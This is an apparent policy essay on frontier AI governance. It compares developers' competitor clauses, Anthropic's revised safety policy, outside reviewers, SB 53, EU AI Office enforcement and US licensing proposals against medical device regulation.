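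The three answers can be combined. A legislature could set a ceiling for catastrophic risk, and a regulator could weigh costs and benefits below it, with compensation for anyone harmed. A developer acting alone can estimate harms and benefits, but it has no obvious authority to set the ceiling for people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

### When a rival's product is worse

A pump maker can't justify keeping a faulty keypad by showing that a rival's is worse. The FDA compares devices with the alternatives, but it also regulates the rival and can act against both pumps. By contrast, an AI developer that holds back a model may just send its customers to a less careful company.

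A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available models and tools already impose. The main argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that if criminals can get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of its benefits.

The argument can fail when several companies use it at once. Suppose companies A and B each have a model that would cause $100 million in damage a year if it were the only one available. Together the models would cause $110 million, because most criminals need only one. Each company accepts up to $20 million in added damage. Each expects the other to release, calculates that its own model would add $10 million, and goes ahead. Both have followed their rules, but the public bears $110 million in damage, of which each company counted only $10 million.

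The calculation also depends on a guess about what the rival will do. B might have held its model back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or might have released it only because A was about to release its own. If B later withdraws its model, the damage A's model adds rises from $10 million to $100 million, even though A has changed nothing. A release that relies on marginal risk should therefore be reviewed whenever a rival's model leaves the market.

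OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The company must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. If two companies both had that last requirement, neither could relax its safeguards below the other's. But the requirement demands little when the rival has almost no safeguards. If the rival's safeguards stop 10% of misuse, safeguards that stop 20% would satisfy it.

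### The commitment Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's competitor clause has broadened over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It committed Anthropic, in that case, to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

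Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That implied it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic removed this language in version 3, released on 24 February. It now promises some safeguards whatever its rivals do, and presents stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry. For example, it no longer commits on its own to security that could stop a government from stealing its models' weights.

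Anthropic's previous policy started with strong safeguards for future models and allowed the company to weaken them if rivals did not match them. The new policy starts with weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective ones where the costs are comparable.

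Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

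The second reason deserves more attention because device makers have the same incentive. A company that must fix every risk it rates as unacceptable has a motive to rate risks as acceptable. Device regulation deals with this by having someone else check the rating, whereas Anthropic made the consequences less automatic.

### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3 but became more positive after studying it. They thought Anthropic could either keep the promise and fall behind when it paused, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because the escape clause would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

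Williams and Freund still worried that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk, and that a report admitting such a risk would attract less attention than a pause. They also worried that other companies might copy the weaker promise without the added transparency, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. If the problem really is collective action, they argued, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

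Their three options leave out a fourth, in which Anthropic kept the commitment and let an independent body decide whether a rival's conduct justified an exception. That would have weakened the incentive to understate marginal risk. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisation could carry out broad external reviews. This is a reasonable objection, but Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could help create such an organisation by committing to work with it.

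Later events support both sides. In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay that postponed training of its next model until January, and Stanton quotes Amodei as writing that no incident prompted it. So a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals. But in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't specify what evidence would convince it.

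Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. This is his own account of his company's influence, but eleven other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. That is some evidence that good practices spread, though weaker ones could spread the same way.

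### What a promise is worth if its author can change it

Suppose breaking a promise to pause would cost a company $1 billion in lost trust. The company will keep the promise if the pause costs $200 million, but has a financial reason to break it if the pause costs $5 billion. Pauses get more expensive as models get more valuable, so the promise is least reliable for the most valuable models, which may also be the most dangerous.

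A promise that a company can revise still has some value, because staff know what to prepare for and the company can't break or rewrite it privately. Nobody could have criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment if it had never made one. But people who took the old policy as binding had relied on something weaker than they thought, and Williams and Freund report that some of them now trust Anthropic less.

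A company could make its criteria harder to revise by freezing them for any model already in testing, so that changes apply only to later models. It could also require a second sign-off, as Anthropic does from its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust when a Risk Report relies on marginal risk. The board and the Trust are part of Anthropic's own governance, but they are at least separate from the executives who run the release.

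California's Senate Bill 53 turns part of the promise into a legal duty, because large developers must follow the framework they publish. They can still change it, provided they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. It is therefore easier for a company to rewrite a promise legally than to ignore it. Under EU law, a company has less control once it has made certain promises. If a developer offers to address a systemic risk during talks with regulators, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

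### How independent are the reviewers?

An independent reviewer needs access to the evidence, freedom from the company's influence, and some power over the result. Existing reviewers differ widely in how much of each they have.

| Reviewer | Independence from the company | Access to evidence | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Government agency, partly funded by industry fees | Can demand evidence before sale | Can refuse |
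| Notified body | Separate organisation, but the manufacturer chooses and pays it | Reviews the manufacturer's files | Can refuse a certificate |
| AI company's leadership | None | Complete | Decides |
| Invited outside testers | Separate, but the company decides whether to invite them | Whatever the company provides | None |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Separate, but Anthropic agreed voluntarily to admit them | Close to an employee's | No announced veto |
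| California, under SB 53 | Government | Published frameworks and incident reports | None in advance |
| EU AI Office | Government | Can demand documents and access to models | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it first |

Device reviewers have well-known weaknesses. They may approve a file without noticing that the factory is making something else. The European Commission's 2012 proposal for new device rules described how the French company PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone, contrary to what its notified body had approved. A notified body may also lose customers if it is too strict. FDA doesn't compete for business, but it accepted the Maestro implant after the device missed its targets.

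Even so, a device maker usually needs permission from someone who can refuse it. Outside testers of AI models can mostly only publish criticism, and may not have time to produce much. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's policy requires an outside party to review a Risk Report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. Williams and Freund call the first condition a very high bar. A separate annual review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but a company could follow such procedures perfectly and still accept too much risk.

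Embedded evaluators could notice problems that a visiting tester would miss. In principle, someone with employee-like access might have found that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for its contractors. But evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions. Rotating the evaluators regularly would help, as would giving them the right to publish without the company's approval.

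### California and the EU

SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this approach as a response to uncertainty, since governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave the public facing serious risks if they wait. Disclosure produces evidence for better rules later. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Officials can't do much verification until California has stronger arrangements for evaluating models and for getting enough information about serious incidents, which the report concludes it needs.

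The EU has more power. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to the summary of the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can evaluate models, including through independent experts and with access to source code. Under *Article 93*, it can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers that don't comply face fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover.

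This is still quite different from device approval. A heart valve maker has to convince FDA that the benefits outweigh the risks before selling the valve, but a frontier developer can release a model in Europe without the AI Office's approval. The Commission has to find the evidence for concern itself before it can order a reduction in risk, so a model stays on the market if the evidence is inconclusive, whereas a valve would not be approved.

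The AI Office also has few people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 members just before the office's enforcement powers took effect. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) put the number of recipients at more than 30, or roughly one for each member of the unit.

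The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical talks with companies and keep its formal powers in reserve. After the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman warned that it could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A small team can probably achieve a lot with credible threats, but it can't check many safety cases in detail.

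### Washington's competing proposals

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary agreements. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that an executive order in June created a voluntary framework for national security assessments and ruled out mandatory licensing before release. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of checks:

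- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The accord could catch failures like Anthropic's missing filters if companies follow it carefully. But the auditor assesses whether the controls work, and the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. The accord is also unenforceable. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

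Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures. In July, a bipartisan group in the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Another House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). In September, Senators Schatz and Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board and penalties of up to $250,000 a day for each violation. A violation lasting a year would cost up to about $91 million, while the EU could fine a company with $50 billion in turnover up to $1.5 billion.

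Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would make developers design their models to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe ones, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the tests. The draft would override state AI laws, which would give companies a single set of rules but leave states unable to make up for the federal tests if those tests turned out to be weak.

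In his November essay, Amodei went further than most of these proposals. He called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for government power to block training and internal use as well as release. He also wanted evaluators embedded at every frontier company and limits on how fast AI capabilities advance. This partly addresses Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic could also benefit from rules that its rivals find harder to meet, which is a reason to examine the proposal's details but not to dismiss it.

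Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto whatever they pass. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton to expect vetoes, while Parthasarathy thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### Should frontier models need a licence?

A licence and a power to block can lead to different decisions when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a power to block, a model goes on sale unless the government finds a reason to stop it, whereas a licence requirement keeps it off the market until the developer shows that it is safe enough. The inconclusive result in the earlier example, where a model solved four of 20 dangerous tasks, could therefore lead to release under a power to block and more testing under a licence requirement.

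The arguments for licensing concern third-party risk and competition. The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised OpenAI for shelving the model but thought it negligent to rely on any private company to make such decisions. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic because of the delay, and companies further behind have strong reasons to ignore safety concerns. Under a licence, OpenAI could still shelve its own models, but the public's representatives would also have a veto. Licensing would also ease the collective action problem, because a company that waited would know its domestic rivals had to meet the same standard. Amodei, quoted by Stanton, says that a single company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely.

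Opponents of licensing worry that a slow licensing office could delay medical research and security tools, and that the people who would have benefited may never know. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favours light rules that address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation. Licensing could also favour large companies, which can afford paperwork that would put a small one out of business. The Senate draft limits its power to block to the most capable models, and limiting licences in the same way would reduce that problem considerably.

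The practical objections are harder to answer. Regulators have no established way to validate a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable, so a licensing office might approve models on weak evidence and give the public false confidence. Officials could also favour companies with political connections. Amodei wants a defined administrative process partly to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. US licensing would not stop a foreign company from publishing a dangerous model's weights.

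These objections are strong reasons not to license every AI product, but weaker reasons to let companies decide alone about models that could cause a catastrophe. The lack of good tests, for example, makes the company's judgment as unreliable as the regulator's. A narrow licence could cover only models above a stated capability threshold, hold them to a risk limit set in advance by the legislature, and require written reasons that a court can review. The regulator would also need a deadline for its decision. If it missed the deadline, automatic approval would reward companies for submitting files too complicated to check, while automatic refusal would let an understaffed office block a model by doing nothing. A short extension followed by a court hearing would avoid both problems.
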